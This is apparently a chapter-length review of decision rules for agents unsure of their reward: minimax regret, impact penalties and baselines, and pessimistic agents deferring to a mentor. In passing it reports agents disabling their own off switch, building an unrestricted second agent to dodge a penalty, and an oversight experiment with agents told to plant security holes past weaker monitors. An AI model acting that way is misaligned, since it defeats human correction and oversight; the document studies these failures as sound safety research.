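An agent that will learn more just before it acts can also prepare several plans. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, give the example of a rescue team that trains for several possible layouts of a disaster area and sees the real one on arrival. In their tests, going from one policy to two always reduced regret the most, and often brought it close to zero. If the man is conscious, the home-care robot might likewise do very well with two plans and one question about the hospital. However, Lutz and colleagues prove that finding even a single best policy is NP-hard in their setting, where policies may not randomise, so no known method can solve every large case quickly.

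### When regret gambles

Adding a constant to all the scores under a reward function doesn't change regret, but multiplying them does. If we multiply both R2 scores in the ambulance example by 30, the man's preference under R2 stays the same, but the regret of calling rises from 1 to 30 and the robot waits. If we instead rescale the scores under each candidate to run from 0 to 1, each option has a regret of 1 under one candidate and 0 under the other, so the rule ranks them equally.

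Somebody therefore has to decide how much a point under one reward function is worth under another. Regan and Boutilier suggest posing their questions as gambles, in which the user chooses between a certain outcome and a given chance of a better one. The answers measure how strongly the user prefers one outcome to another, but only relative to the outcomes in the gamble, so the designer still has to assume that those outcomes matter equally under every candidate reward function.

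The rule can also recommend reckless actions. Suppose an agent manages an old woman's savings and can either leave them alone or invest them all in her grandson's business. Under R1 she wants above all to see him succeed, and under R2 she wants security.

| Option | R1 | R2 | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (leave the savings) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Act (invest) | 100 | −90 | −90 | 90 |

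A maximin agent leaves the savings alone, while a minimax-regret agent invests them because missing a gain of 100 would cause more regret than losing 90. The minimax-regret agent would invest even if R1 had a probability of only 1 per cent, in which case investing has an expected score of −88.1. An agent that maximises expected reward would invest only if R1 had a probability above 9/19, or about 47 per cent.

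Part of the problem may be that the table scores waiting too low. If the agent can ask the woman tomorrow and then invest, waiting loses little under R1 and should perhaps score 95 there. The largest regret from waiting is then 5, so the agent waits. Minimax regret therefore leads to a reasonable choice here if the scores include the value of keeping the option open. If the offer expires tonight, waiting doesn't keep the option open, and the agent still gambles under minimax regret.

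A different oddity is that learning of a new option can change the agent's choice even if it rejects that option. Suppose the agent could buy an annuity, which would pay the woman an income for life but tie up her money permanently. The annuity scores −50 under R1 and 20 under R2. The best score under R2 is now 20, so the largest regret of investing rises from 90 to 110. Leaving the savings alone still has a largest regret of 100, and the annuity has one of 150. Learning of the annuity therefore makes the agent switch from investing to leaving the savings alone.

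Neither maximin nor expected reward can reverse its ranking of two options in this way, because each scores an option independently of the others. A defender of regret can correctly reply that investing forgoes more under R2 once an annuity is available. But an artificial agent usually generates its own options by searching, so its decision could depend on which bad options the search happened to find. Anyone able to add options could also steer the agent by adding ones it would reject.

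Randomising can improve the worst case in expectation. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning with uncertain models, includes an example of worst-case planning over rewards in which the best policy randomises evenly. In the savings example without the annuity, an agent that invests with probability 10/19 reduces its largest expected regret from 90 to about 47. But that figure is an average over many imagined tosses of a weighted coin, and the woman gets only one. If it goes the wrong way, she is still 90 or 100 points worse off than she could have been.

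### Gardiner's conditions

Maximin looks absurd in the ambulance example but quite reasonable in the savings example. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered an account of the difference in 2006, when he defended a "core" precautionary principle. He built on Rawls, who had not recommended maximin for every decision. Gardiner argued that maximin is appropriate when the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. He added that the threats must be realistic, so that people don't have to base every decision on far-fetched disasters.

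The ambulance example does not meet these conditions. The man would gain a great deal from treatment if R1 is right, and −6 is barely worse than −5. The savings example could meet them if the woman already has enough to live on and losing that would ruin her. The conditions sort the two examples as most people would, but whether they capture precaution in general is disputed. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that precautionary practices are too diverse to rank on a single scale of strength with Gardiner's principle in the middle.

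It is unclear whether an agent with a reward posterior meets the first condition. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two possible grounds for attending to the worst case. The first is that we should decide as if probabilities were unfavourable when we cannot assign sharp ones. The second is that worse outcomes deserve more weight in their own right. The first ground seems not to apply to a Bayesian agent, which always has sharp probabilities. But its probabilities for unfamiliar things come mostly from its prior, and its designers may have little reason to trust them. I would count the condition as met in a really new situation, though rough knowledge of the probabilities is sometimes enough to decide. In the ambulance example, the robot only needs to be confident that R1 has a probability above 4 per cent.

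The condition about gains is harder to meet. An agent that adds up rewards values the hundredth point as much as the first, so it never comes to care less about further gains. If its designers think gains beyond some point matter little, they have to build that into the reward, for instance by capping it. Realism is a problem too, because a broad posterior includes reward functions that no person holds, such as those that made the Lavaland robot avoid gold. Someone has to decide which candidates are too far-fetched to count, and nobody will have done that for a situation the designers did not foresee.

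The conditions also assume that maximin guarantees a tolerable outcome. If leaving the man on the floor could kill him, and so could moving him, no option has an acceptable worst outcome, and Gardiner's principle doesn't apply. He answers Sunstein by limiting precaution to cases with an acceptable option, which is a fair defence of precaution but doesn't help the robot in the hallway. With minimax regret, the robot can at least choose an action. That choice deserves some trust if the designers have a sound basis for comparing the scales, and if a missed gain in that situation really is as bad as an equal loss.

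### Regret as a training objective

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) apply the same idea to training in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model scores a language model's possible responses to a prompt. The researchers assume that the true scores may differ from these by at most δ in total, and train the language model to minimise its largest regret within that range.

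Suppose the reward model scores two responses 1 and 0, and δ is 2. Worst-case training gives each response a probability of 50 per cent, which ignores the reward model's ranking. Minimax regret gives the first response 75 per cent and the second 25, so it hedges but still uses the evidence about which response is better.

In the researchers' main comparison, the regret-trained model reached a peak score of 1.43 on a "gold" reward held out from training. GRPO and PPO, two standard methods that treat the reward model as correct, reached 1.27 and 1.20, and worst-case training reached only 0.79. These scores don't measure any harm that pessimism might have prevented, but they suggest that worst-case training sacrificed a lot of quality. Regret training also has a limit in this setting, because it relies on the reward model being roughly right. As δ grows, the best policy approaches an equal probability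 for every possible response, and most possible strings of text are nonsense.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used regret to address a different problem, goal misgeneralisation. An agent with this problem keeps its skills in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, because that goal nearly always led to the right behaviour in training. Their main example is a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In training, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that has learned to go to the corner does almost as well as one that has learned to find cheese.

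If scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in 1 per cent of the training mazes, the corner-seeking mouse loses at most 0.01 on average. Ordinary training that stops within 0.01 of the best average score may therefore produce this mouse. Minimax-regret training finds the mazes where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible score, which here are those with the cheese outside the corner, and trains on them. The researchers prove that a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best possible score on any mixture of the mazes, provided it can see which maze it is in.

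The researchers tested this in three kinds of maze: the corner task, one with a dish that usually held the cheese, and one with keys and chests, where the mouse could learn to collect keys for their own sake. The share of training mazes that distinguished the right goal from the wrong one ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They then tested each trained policy on 256 mazes that distinguished the two goals.

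In the corner and key tasks, ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the training mazes were distinguishing. In the dish task, the threshold was about 1 per cent. All the regret-based methods learned the right goal in the corner task at 1 per cent, and some at lower shares. The most flexible method edits mazes to make new ones like those with high regret. When the researchers gave it the exact best score for each maze, it was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero.

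Without that help, the method had to estimate the best possible score from the highest one it had seen, and in the key task it did worse than ordinary training. The mouse rarely opened many chests by chance in the distinguishing mazes, so the method underestimated the best possible score there and missed the regret. Researchers are still working on how to estimate regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy, and instead selects situations that the agent can solve only some of the time. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) works on better estimates.

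Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried maximin, training on the mazes where the mouse scored lowest. In the corner task, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80 per cent of the mazes selected for training, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary corner mazes. The mouse learned nothing from the unsolvable mazes, and the resulting policies performed poorly even on easy ones. As with the third candidate in the ambulance example, maximin concentrated on cases where no choice could help, which regret would have given no weight.

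These results concern uncertainty about the situation, not about the reward. The researchers assume that the reward signal is reliable in the rare mazes, though they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly those cases. Their guarantee also weakens when the agent cannot tell which situation it is in. If we treat the savings example's two reward functions as two hidden situations, even the best randomised policy has a maximum expected regret of about 47. Under the weakened guarantee, the agent can therefore fall about 47 points short when the woman wants security, and the minimax-regret policy falls short by exactly that much.

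## Impact penalties when doing nothing causes harm

Unlike worst-case planning and minimax regret, an impact penalty doesn't require a list of reward functions that the designers might have meant. The designer writes a reward for the task and subtracts points for changing the world, hoping that an agent that changes little will do little damage, whatever people turn out to want. Measuring change requires a baseline, and most proposals use what would happen if the agent did nothing. This baseline works badly when doing nothing leads to a crash.

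### The parts of a penalty

Most proposals fit one general form, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, use to sort out their problems:

total reward = R(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here R is the reward the designer wrote, s is the agent's current state, and b is the baseline state. The function d measures how far s is from b, and λ sets how much that distance matters. A penalty is more flexible than a ban because a large enough reward can outweigh it. If the reward for making an omelette is large, the agent can still break the eggs it needs, but it would not break a vase to save a few seconds.

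*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a distance measure called relative reachability. It considers every state the agent could have reached from the baseline and penalizes the agent for those it can no longer reach, or can reach only more slowly. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a second measure, attainable utility preservation, which uses a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, it compares the best score the agent could still get with the best score it could get from the baseline, and penalizes any difference, whether an increase or a decrease.

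The penalty appeals to a designer who is unsure of the reward because its auxiliary functions need not be right. Turner and his co-authors argue that an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary objectives often stays able to pursue the correct one, even though nobody has written it down. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that even randomly generated auxiliary rewards made agents in small grid worlds behave cautiously and still do their tasks. This is an advantage over the Lavaland planner, which could avoid the lava only because its posterior happened to include reward functions that gave lava a very low reward.

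Lindner and colleagues note that Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the written reward might be. A designer with more doubts chooses a larger λ, which keeps the agent closer to the baseline, but this is sensible only if the baseline itself is good.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer and the agent has to walk to a goal square. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. An agent penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility therefore took the dish off the belt on its way past, which the researchers call interference.

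Using inaction from the start as the baseline avoids this problem. The agent compares the present with what the world would be like now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, measured how much this helps in an agent rewarded for staying able to do other tasks later. The agent interfered with the sushi once per episode without a baseline, and never when the baseline was inaction from the start. In a version that estimated the rewards with a neural network, the baseline reduced the interference rate from 0.64 to 0.05.

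Stepwise inaction makes a narrower comparison, between the present and what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. This misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, then by the time the vase lands, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at the latest step. Designers therefore usually add inaction rollouts, which are simulations of the future in which the agent does nothing more. One rollout starts after the agent's action and the other after the null action, and the agent is penalized for the difference between them.

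### A car on a bend

Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it can be disastrous for an agent with continuous control of something, such as a car on a motorway. A stepwise inaction baseline compares the agent's actions with the crash that would follow from letting go of the wheel. A baseline of inaction from the start has the same problem if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was moving.

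Suppose the car is entering a bend followed by a long straight road, so one turn of the wheel is enough. Ten later tasks depend on the car or its contents. A crash would make all ten impossible, and a sharp turn would make one impossible by spilling the passenger's coffee. Getting round the bend earns 5 points, and d is the share of the ten tasks that the action makes possible or impossible compared with the crash.

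| Action | Tasks still possible | Score if any change costs points | Score if only lost options cost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (crash) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steer smoothly | 10 | 5 − λ | 5 |
| Steer sharply | 9 | 5 − 0.9λ | 5 |

An impact penalty that penalizes any change, as in attainable utility preservation, also penalizes the car for steering to safety. If the penalty weight λ is above about 5.6, the car crashes. At any lower positive λ, it steers sharply rather than smoothly, because spilling the coffee makes the outcome slightly more like the wreck and so reduces the penalty. A designer who raises λ because the written reward might be wrong also makes the crash more likely.

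A penalty on lost options alone, as in relative reachability, works better in the car example. Steering removes no options that the crash would have left, so it incurs no penalty at any value of λ. But the penalty also ignores any damage that the crash would have done anyway, such as the spilt coffee. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem in their 2018 paper, with a car on a winding road where the default is always a crash. The penalty would still apply to a postbox that the sharp turn knocked over and the wreck would have missed.

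Penalising only lost options has a drawback, which appeared in the 2018 tests when an agent could disable its own off switch. With inaction from the start as the baseline, agents penalised only for lost options disabled the switch, while those penalised for any difference did not. An agent that stays on keeps more options open, so a designer who worries about agents gaining power has a reason to penalise gains as well. Krakovna and colleagues accept that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making improvements, of which steering out of a crash is an extreme case.

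Rollouts add a complication on a winding road because they simulate the agent taking one action and then doing nothing. In the simulation, a car that steers round one bend crashes at the next. Nearly every action therefore seems to end in a similar crash, and the penalty hardly distinguishes between the actions. Lindner and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that jumps and cannot plan its landing, because the rollout allows it no further actions. They suggest simulating the agent's own policy after the action instead of inaction.

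### The vase on the belt and the vase behind the door

The two inaction baselines also disagree about when an agent should undo its own work, which researchers call offsetting.

In another of the 2018 tests, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. An intact vase counts as a change from the inaction baseline, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing from the start. Suppose it would have broken at step 5, and the penalty for an intact vase is 2 points a step from then on. If the agent leaves the vase safe, the penalty reaches 30 points by the end of the episode. If it puts the vase back, the penalty is only the few points that build up before the vase breaks. The agent keeps its 50 points either way, so it takes the vase off the belt, collects the reward and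 puts the vase back.

Five of the eight penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline produced this behaviour. Two avoided it because they ignored reversible changes and so did not penalise lifting the vase off the belt, and one avoided it some of the time. Under stepwise inaction, the penalty applies once, when the agent lifts the vase, so the agent has no reason to put it back. All eight penalties worked with that baseline.

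The 2020 paper gives the reverse case, in which an agent has to go to the shop. It opens the front door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Suppose the trip earns 10 points, the time spent closing the door subtracts half a point, and a broken vase subtracts 3.

Under stepwise inaction with rollouts, the agent loses the 3 points as soon as it opens the door, because doing nothing from then on would break the vase. Closing the door does not restore them. Leaving the door open scores 7 and closing it scores 6.5. If the penalty covers any change, closing it scores 3.5, because an intact vase now differs from the default. Inaction from the start instead compares the outcome with one where the agent stayed at home and the vase stayed whole. Leaving the door open still scores 7, but closing it scores 9.5.

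Inaction from the start therefore gives the wrong incentive in the belt example and the right one in the door example, and stepwise inaction does the reverse. Saving the vase is the purpose of the belt task, whereas opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop. Neither baseline distinguishes between these two kinds of effect, so inaction from the start encourages the agent to undo both, and stepwise inaction encourages it to undo neither.

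Using the starting state as the baseline works in both vase cases and at the bend, because the vase and the car were intact at the start. But it also makes the agent take away the customer's sushi.

| Case | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on the belt | Takes the dish | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Vase on the belt | Keeps it safe | Usually puts it back | Keeps it safe |
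| Vase behind the door | Closes the door | Closes the door | Leaves the door open |
| Car taken over on a bend | Steers smoothly | Crashes or ignores the coffee | Crashes or ignores the coffee |

Krakovna and colleagues prefer the baseline of inaction from the start, and they would handle the belt example by changing the task reward. If the agent earns points in every state where the vase is whole, not only when it rescues the vase, it has a reason to leave the vase alone. They argue that it is fair to ask a designer to specify what the task should achieve, but not to list everything the agent should not do.

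Lindner and colleagues have three objections to rewarding an agent for keeping its task complete. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore damage that follows from the completed task. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. An agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished also has a reason to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal diagram instead, so that the agent leaves alone whatever follows from reaching its goal and can undo the rest. They have worked this out only for tasks with a definite goal state.

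Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, think some offsetting over a short period is desirable, as with the door, but warn that reversing an old change can do severe harm because other people may have relied on it. If an agent built a bridge ten years ago and people have since moved house to use it, removing the bridge would bring the world closer to the baseline in one sense but hurt everybody who had moved.

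### Restricting actions it would never take

Stuart Armstrong, who wrote an early paper on low-impact AI with Benjamin Levinstein, has argued that these baselines also make an agent inconsistent over time. He means that the agent would give up some reward now to limit its later choices.

In his example, a robot on a grid gets a reward for reaching a blue button. The penalty depends on its ability to reach a red button, which it gets no reward for pressing. Suppose this ability is 0.9 to the power of the robot's distance from the red button, and the direct route to the blue button takes the robot from seven squares away from the red button to three and then back to seven. Its ability rises from about 0.48 to 0.73 and falls again, so under stepwise inaction it incurs a penalty for a total change of about 0.50.

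Now suppose the robot can first block itself from moving south, towards the red button, for a long time. Its ability to reach the button drops almost to zero, for a penalty of at most 0.48. It can then walk straight to the blue button without further penalty. The robot was never going to move south to the red button, and it gives up the option only because the penalty depends on what it could do. Armstrong shows that the other two baselines create the same incentive.

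One reply is that including the block in the description of the world removes the inconsistency, because the penalty is then an ordinary reward that depends on the state. But the reward still depends on whether the robot has blocked itself, which the designer did not intend. Naiff and Goel discuss a related loophole, also due to Armstrong. A penalty on gains in the agent's own abilities may not apply to a second agent that it builds, so the first agent can remain weak by the penalty's measure while the second acts without restriction.

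### Why better prediction can stop the agent

In the examples so far, each action has had a few clear effects, but in many real environments small differences grow. Walking down a street, for example, slightly alters the weather weeks later. If ordinary actions all lead to a world very different from the one in which the agent did nothing, they all carry a heavy penalty.

Suppose an agent can do nothing for 0 points, do its task properly for 5, or take a harmful shortcut for 6. The shortcut is at distance 1 from the baseline, and the proper method is at distance d. The proper method beats doing nothing if the penalty weight λ is below 5/d, and it beats the shortcut if λ is above 1/(1 − d).

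| Distance of the proper method | Values of λ that work |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 1.01 to 500 |
| 0.8 | 5 to 6.25 |
| 0.95 | None |

Almost any reasonable guess for λ works when the distance is 0.01. When the distance is 0.95, the agent stops altogether if λ is above 6 and takes the shortcut if λ is below 6.

The middle row shows why tuning is risky. The usual advice is to start with a large λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. If the designer tries 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4, the agent does nothing at the first four values and takes the harmful shortcut at the fifth, because the safe range lies between 4 and 8. Naiff and Goel add that people may not notice when λ has left the safe range, since the agent may foresee long-term harm that people don't.

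Lindner and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction. An agent with a crude world model doesn't predict that its walk will affect the weather, so it assigns the walk a distance of 0.01. An agent with an excellent model of physics can trace the consequences and might assign the same walk 0.95. Both agents penalize the harmful shortcut, so better prediction mainly raises the penalty on harmless actions. Making the agent worse at prediction wouldn't solve this, because it needs to predict side effects to avoid them.

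Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing the world in coarser terms, so that the agent compares air pressure or share prices and ignores the positions of atoms. This helps, but a storm shows up even in coarse terms, and an advanced agent may revise the terms as it learns. A coarse description can also give weight to the wrong things. Naiff and Goel cite Armstrong's argument about an agent that finds its actions will shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everybody on Earth would be trivial in comparison. The measure therefore has to reflect what people care about, which the penalty was supposed to spare designers from specifying.

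Another proposal is to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of single futures. A walk changes which storms occur but hardly changes how likely storms are, so harmless actions would again incur only small penalties. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues considered this promising but knew of no working version.

Comparing only the overall chance of each outcome conflicts with something Krakovna and colleagues want from a baseline. In an example from their 2020 paper, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. They want the agent not to interfere on those occasions and not to break the vase on the others. Under this comparison, the agent could keep the person out and then break the vase one time in ten without incurring any penalty for the vase. Comparing with one particular future prevents this but makes the penalty sensitive to small disturbances again.

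### Does a default have to be safe?

Krakovna and colleagues respond to the moving car example by saying that a baseline policy represents what happens by default and need not be safe. Doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but in their view the agent does not cause them, so they are not side effects of its actions. The baseline is meant to filter out events the agent did not cause, while the task reward specifies what should happen.

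This is a good answer when the agent is a bystander. The robot in the restaurant didn't cause the customer to eat the sushi, and a designer who wants robots to leave other people's affairs alone needs some way to specify that. If the penalty applies only to lost options, the answer also solves much of the car's problem, because steering incurs no penalty and a modest reward for arriving will make the car steer.

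The argument for filtering out the consequences of inaction is much less convincing when the agent is already in charge. If a driver lets go of the wheel on a bend, we say that the driver caused the crash. The same is true of an agent that has taken over driving a car, running a power station or caring for an old man, because other people have stopped doing the job. Filtering out the consequences of the agent's inaction then excludes most of what it is responsible for.

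Part of the reply still holds if we set the baseline further back. If the car was parked when the agent started, inaction from the start means the car never moved, so a crash counts as a large change. Armstrong and Levinstein go back further and define the baseline as a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on. In that world, a human is probably driving the car, and the old man's family may have hired a carer. I think this is the most sensible inaction baseline for an agent that replaces a person.

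But the agent then has to predict what those people would have done, perhaps years after they handed over the work. If nobody would have taken the agent's place, the harm would have happened anyway, so the baseline includes it. Marklund and colleagues' definition of catastrophic performance gives the same result for the robot that watches a flood.

### Replacing the null action

The obvious fix is to use a better baseline than doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues consider using a policy that experts know to be safe, and the 2018 paper suggests following the road. If the baseline car takes the bend smoothly, smooth steering has a distance of 0 from the baseline, sharp steering 0.1 and crashing 1. The agent then steers smoothly at every positive λ, whether the penalty applies to any change or only to lost options.

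The cost is that somebody has to write the policy. Krakovna and colleagues say it is hard to define such a baseline without reference to the task, and Lindner and colleagues say that writing one takes time and isn't always feasible. They called safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that researchers must solve before anyone can use impact penalties there. A baseline that follows the road must also cope with ice, roadworks and a child in the road. A policy that can do all this is most of the way to being a self-driving car, and its designers have to get it right in situations they did not foresee. (Learning the policy from data instead brings its own problems.)

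I still think the repair is worth making where possible, because a baseline doesn't have to complete the task. A policy that slows the car and pulls over is easier to write than one that drives across a city, and it is nearly always better than letting go of the wheel.

Recent work has done more to tune λ than to find a baseline. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to agents built on language models. The main agent scores several possible actions, one of which is a designated baseline action. A group of weaker models, the overseers, also scores each action, and the penalty is the sum of the differences between their scores for that action and their scores for the baseline. After each step the system updates λ:

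new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the harm just observed, from 0 to 1, α is the average rate of harm that the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Harm raises λ and harmless steps lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that after t + 1 steps the average harm is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1)

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is a value at which the agent always takes the baseline action. The extra term shrinks towards zero, and the result holds however awkward the sequence of situations. This deals neatly with the problem of choosing λ by hand, but the proof assumes that the baseline action never does any harm.

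With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a step with harm of 1 raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless steps to cancel one harmful one. Once λ passes λ̄, the agent always takes the baseline action. If that action does harm more than one time in twenty, λ keeps rising and the agent never does anything else. For example, if a driving agent's baseline were to let go of the wheel, each resulting crash would raise λ further, and the agent would need more harmless steps before it steered again.

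The experiments avoided this by using baselines that were harmless by the experiments' own measures. In the first experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems. The most thorough patch had a 50 per cent chance of coming from an agent told to insert a security hole. The baseline was the least thorough patch, which never came from such an agent. Ten overseers, each a smaller model that saw only four other files, scored every patch.

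Always taking the most thorough patch solved 29.0 per cent of the problems but let a security hole through in 55.0 per cent of cases. Always taking the baseline solved 12.0 per cent and let none through. With a target of 5 per cent, λ held the rate of security holes to 5.0 per cent, but the system solved only 14.3 per cent of the problems, losing most of the benefit of the thorough patches. That rate stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the target under four different baselines. However, the evaluation did not count failing to fix a problem as harm, so a weak patch would have had a perfect safety score even if it left open a security hole that attackers were already using.

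The second experiment used text adventure games in which the player can lie, steal or hurt people. These games have no "do nothing" action, so Overman and Bayati used the available action with the fewest ethical violations as the baseline, and counted only violations above that number as harm. In one game, an agent without the penalty committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5 per cent. With a target of 15 per cent, the rate was 12.7 per cent and the agent's average reward was about the same, 55.5 against 54.0. Always taking the baseline action reduced the rate to zero and the reward to 35.0.

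I think this second baseline is better than inaction. It resembles regret because it compares each action with the least harmful one available, so it still works when every option does some harm. On the bend, it would favor steering. But someone or something has to judge which action is least harmful. In the games, another language model did this using a list of violations people had written in advance, which a designer facing an unfamiliar situation would not have.

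Overman and Bayati acknowledge that choosing a baseline is difficult in some domains and that their method, which controls an average rate of harm, is less suited to very rare catastrophes. Lindner and colleagues suggest that in hard cases, a high penalty could instead prompt the agent to ask its designer what to do. This would work only if the designer could answer in time to prevent the harm.

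## Agents that defer to a mentor

If a mentor can look at the situation and say what to do, the designer doesn't have to choose a baseline in advance, and researchers have proved strong results about agents that defer to a mentor. Most of these proofs assume that the mentor always answers immediately, while proofs for agents without a mentor assume that doing nothing is always harmless.

### A pessimist with a mentor

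*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent for designers who cannot list all the bad outcomes they want to avoid. The agent considers a set of world-models, programs that predict the agent's next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far and the action it takes. Each world-model includes a guess about what earns reward, so the agent's uncertainty about the world includes uncertainty about the reward. The agent starts with a prior over the world-models and updates it by Bayes' rule.

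At each step, the agent ranks the world-models by probability and takes them from the top of the list until their total probability exceeds a number β, which the designer sets between 0 and 1. It then looks for the policy with the best worst case among those models:

π* = argmax over π of min over ν in the top set of V(π, ν)

Here V(π, ν) is the expected future reward of policy π if world-model ν is true, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The pessimistic value is the minimum of V for the chosen policy over the world-models being considered.

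Suppose the home-care robot can follow its usual routine or reorganise the medicine cupboard, which nobody has done before.

| World-model | Probability | Usual routine | Reorganise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Second | 25% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Third | 5% | 0.6 | 0 |

When β is 0.9, the robot considers only the first two models. Reorganising the cupboard has a worst case of 0.8 under those models, so the robot does it. When β is 0.96, the robot considers all three models and keeps to its routine.

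The agent next decides whether to defer. It has probabilities for models of the mentor as well as models of the world. It draws one of each at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and works out how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. In the example, where the pessimistic value is 0.6, suppose the agent draws a mentor who would score 0.9, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The robot then defers with a probability of 15 per cent.

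If the pessimistic value is zero, the agent always defers. This would happen in the hallway if β were high enough. For each option, whether lifting the man, calling an ambulance or leaving him on the floor, the robot would consider some world-model in which that option earns no reward from then on, so it would let the nurse decide. The agent treats doing nothing like any other option, which is an advantage over a penalty measured from inaction.

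### Three results

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the models the agent considers. They also assume that real rewards never fall below some small positive number, so the agent never receives the zero reward it guards against.

Their first result is that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. It can also do better. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns ½, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

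This result is weaker because it compares the agent with a mentor starting "from the same position." *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) groups it with guarantees that measure performance relative to the agent's earlier errors. An agent that has already ruined everything satisfies such a guarantee if the mentor could do no better from there.

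The second result is that the probability of deferring falls towards zero over time.

The third result concerns safety. It applies to any event that a computer could recognise from the agent's history within certain limits on time and memory. If β is high enough, the agent will probably never cause the event unless the mentor has already caused it.

The proof uses an imaginary copy of the true world in which all reward stops for ever once the event occurs. Until then, the copy and the original make identical predictions, so no evidence can separate them, just as no amount of coffee-making on empty counters could settle the value of the vase. The copy therefore keeps a fixed fraction c of the true model's probability. If β is high enough to include the copy, causing the event has a pessimistic value of zero, and the agent either does something else or defers. The probability that the agent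 never causes the event first is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.001, the designer needs a β of 0.999999 for a 99 per cent guarantee. More complicated events have a smaller c and need a higher β. The designer can in effect raise w by letting the mentor act alone for a while before the agent starts.

For this guarantee, the designer needs only a limit on how hard the disaster would be to recognise. Nobody has to define "bad" or foresee the particular disaster.

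### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem places no limits on what the mentor may cause, so it covers only disasters that the mentor would avoid. Once the mentor has caused an event, the event has a precedent, and the theorem no longer rules out the agent repeating it. If a carer once pulled a fallen patient up by the arms, the robot may do the same.

The theorem defines events by the agent's own record of actions and observations. If the robot's sensors do not register a patient's broken hip, its record may not distinguish this patient from one who merely slipped. Pulling the patient up may then not count as an unprecedented event, even if no one with a broken hip has been pulled up before.

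Delayed harm is also harder to cover. In a forum post about the paper, Michael Cohen (2020) explains that taking an action that will eventually cause some event is itself an event, so the theorem can apply to it. However, taking that action may be much harder to recognise as an event than the final outcome, in which case the guarantee requires a higher β or does not cover it.

In the model, the mentor also always responds to a deferral by choosing an action within the same time step. If the nurse does not pick up the phone and the pessimistic value is zero, all the robot's policies are tied at zero, and Cohen and Hutter let the agent break ties arbitrarily. The rule then gives the robot no reason to call an ambulance rather than stand still or do something much worse. The designer would have to add another fallback for this case, and would again have to know what was safe.

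### How much pessimism is useful?

Cohen acknowledged in the post that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it acted, and that he did not know how useful it would be at a level of pessimism "where we could be confident it is safe". The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, took this to mean that an agent with a safe β might always defer, and so be useless. As with impact penalties, he doubted that a method designed without any knowledge of human values could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI.

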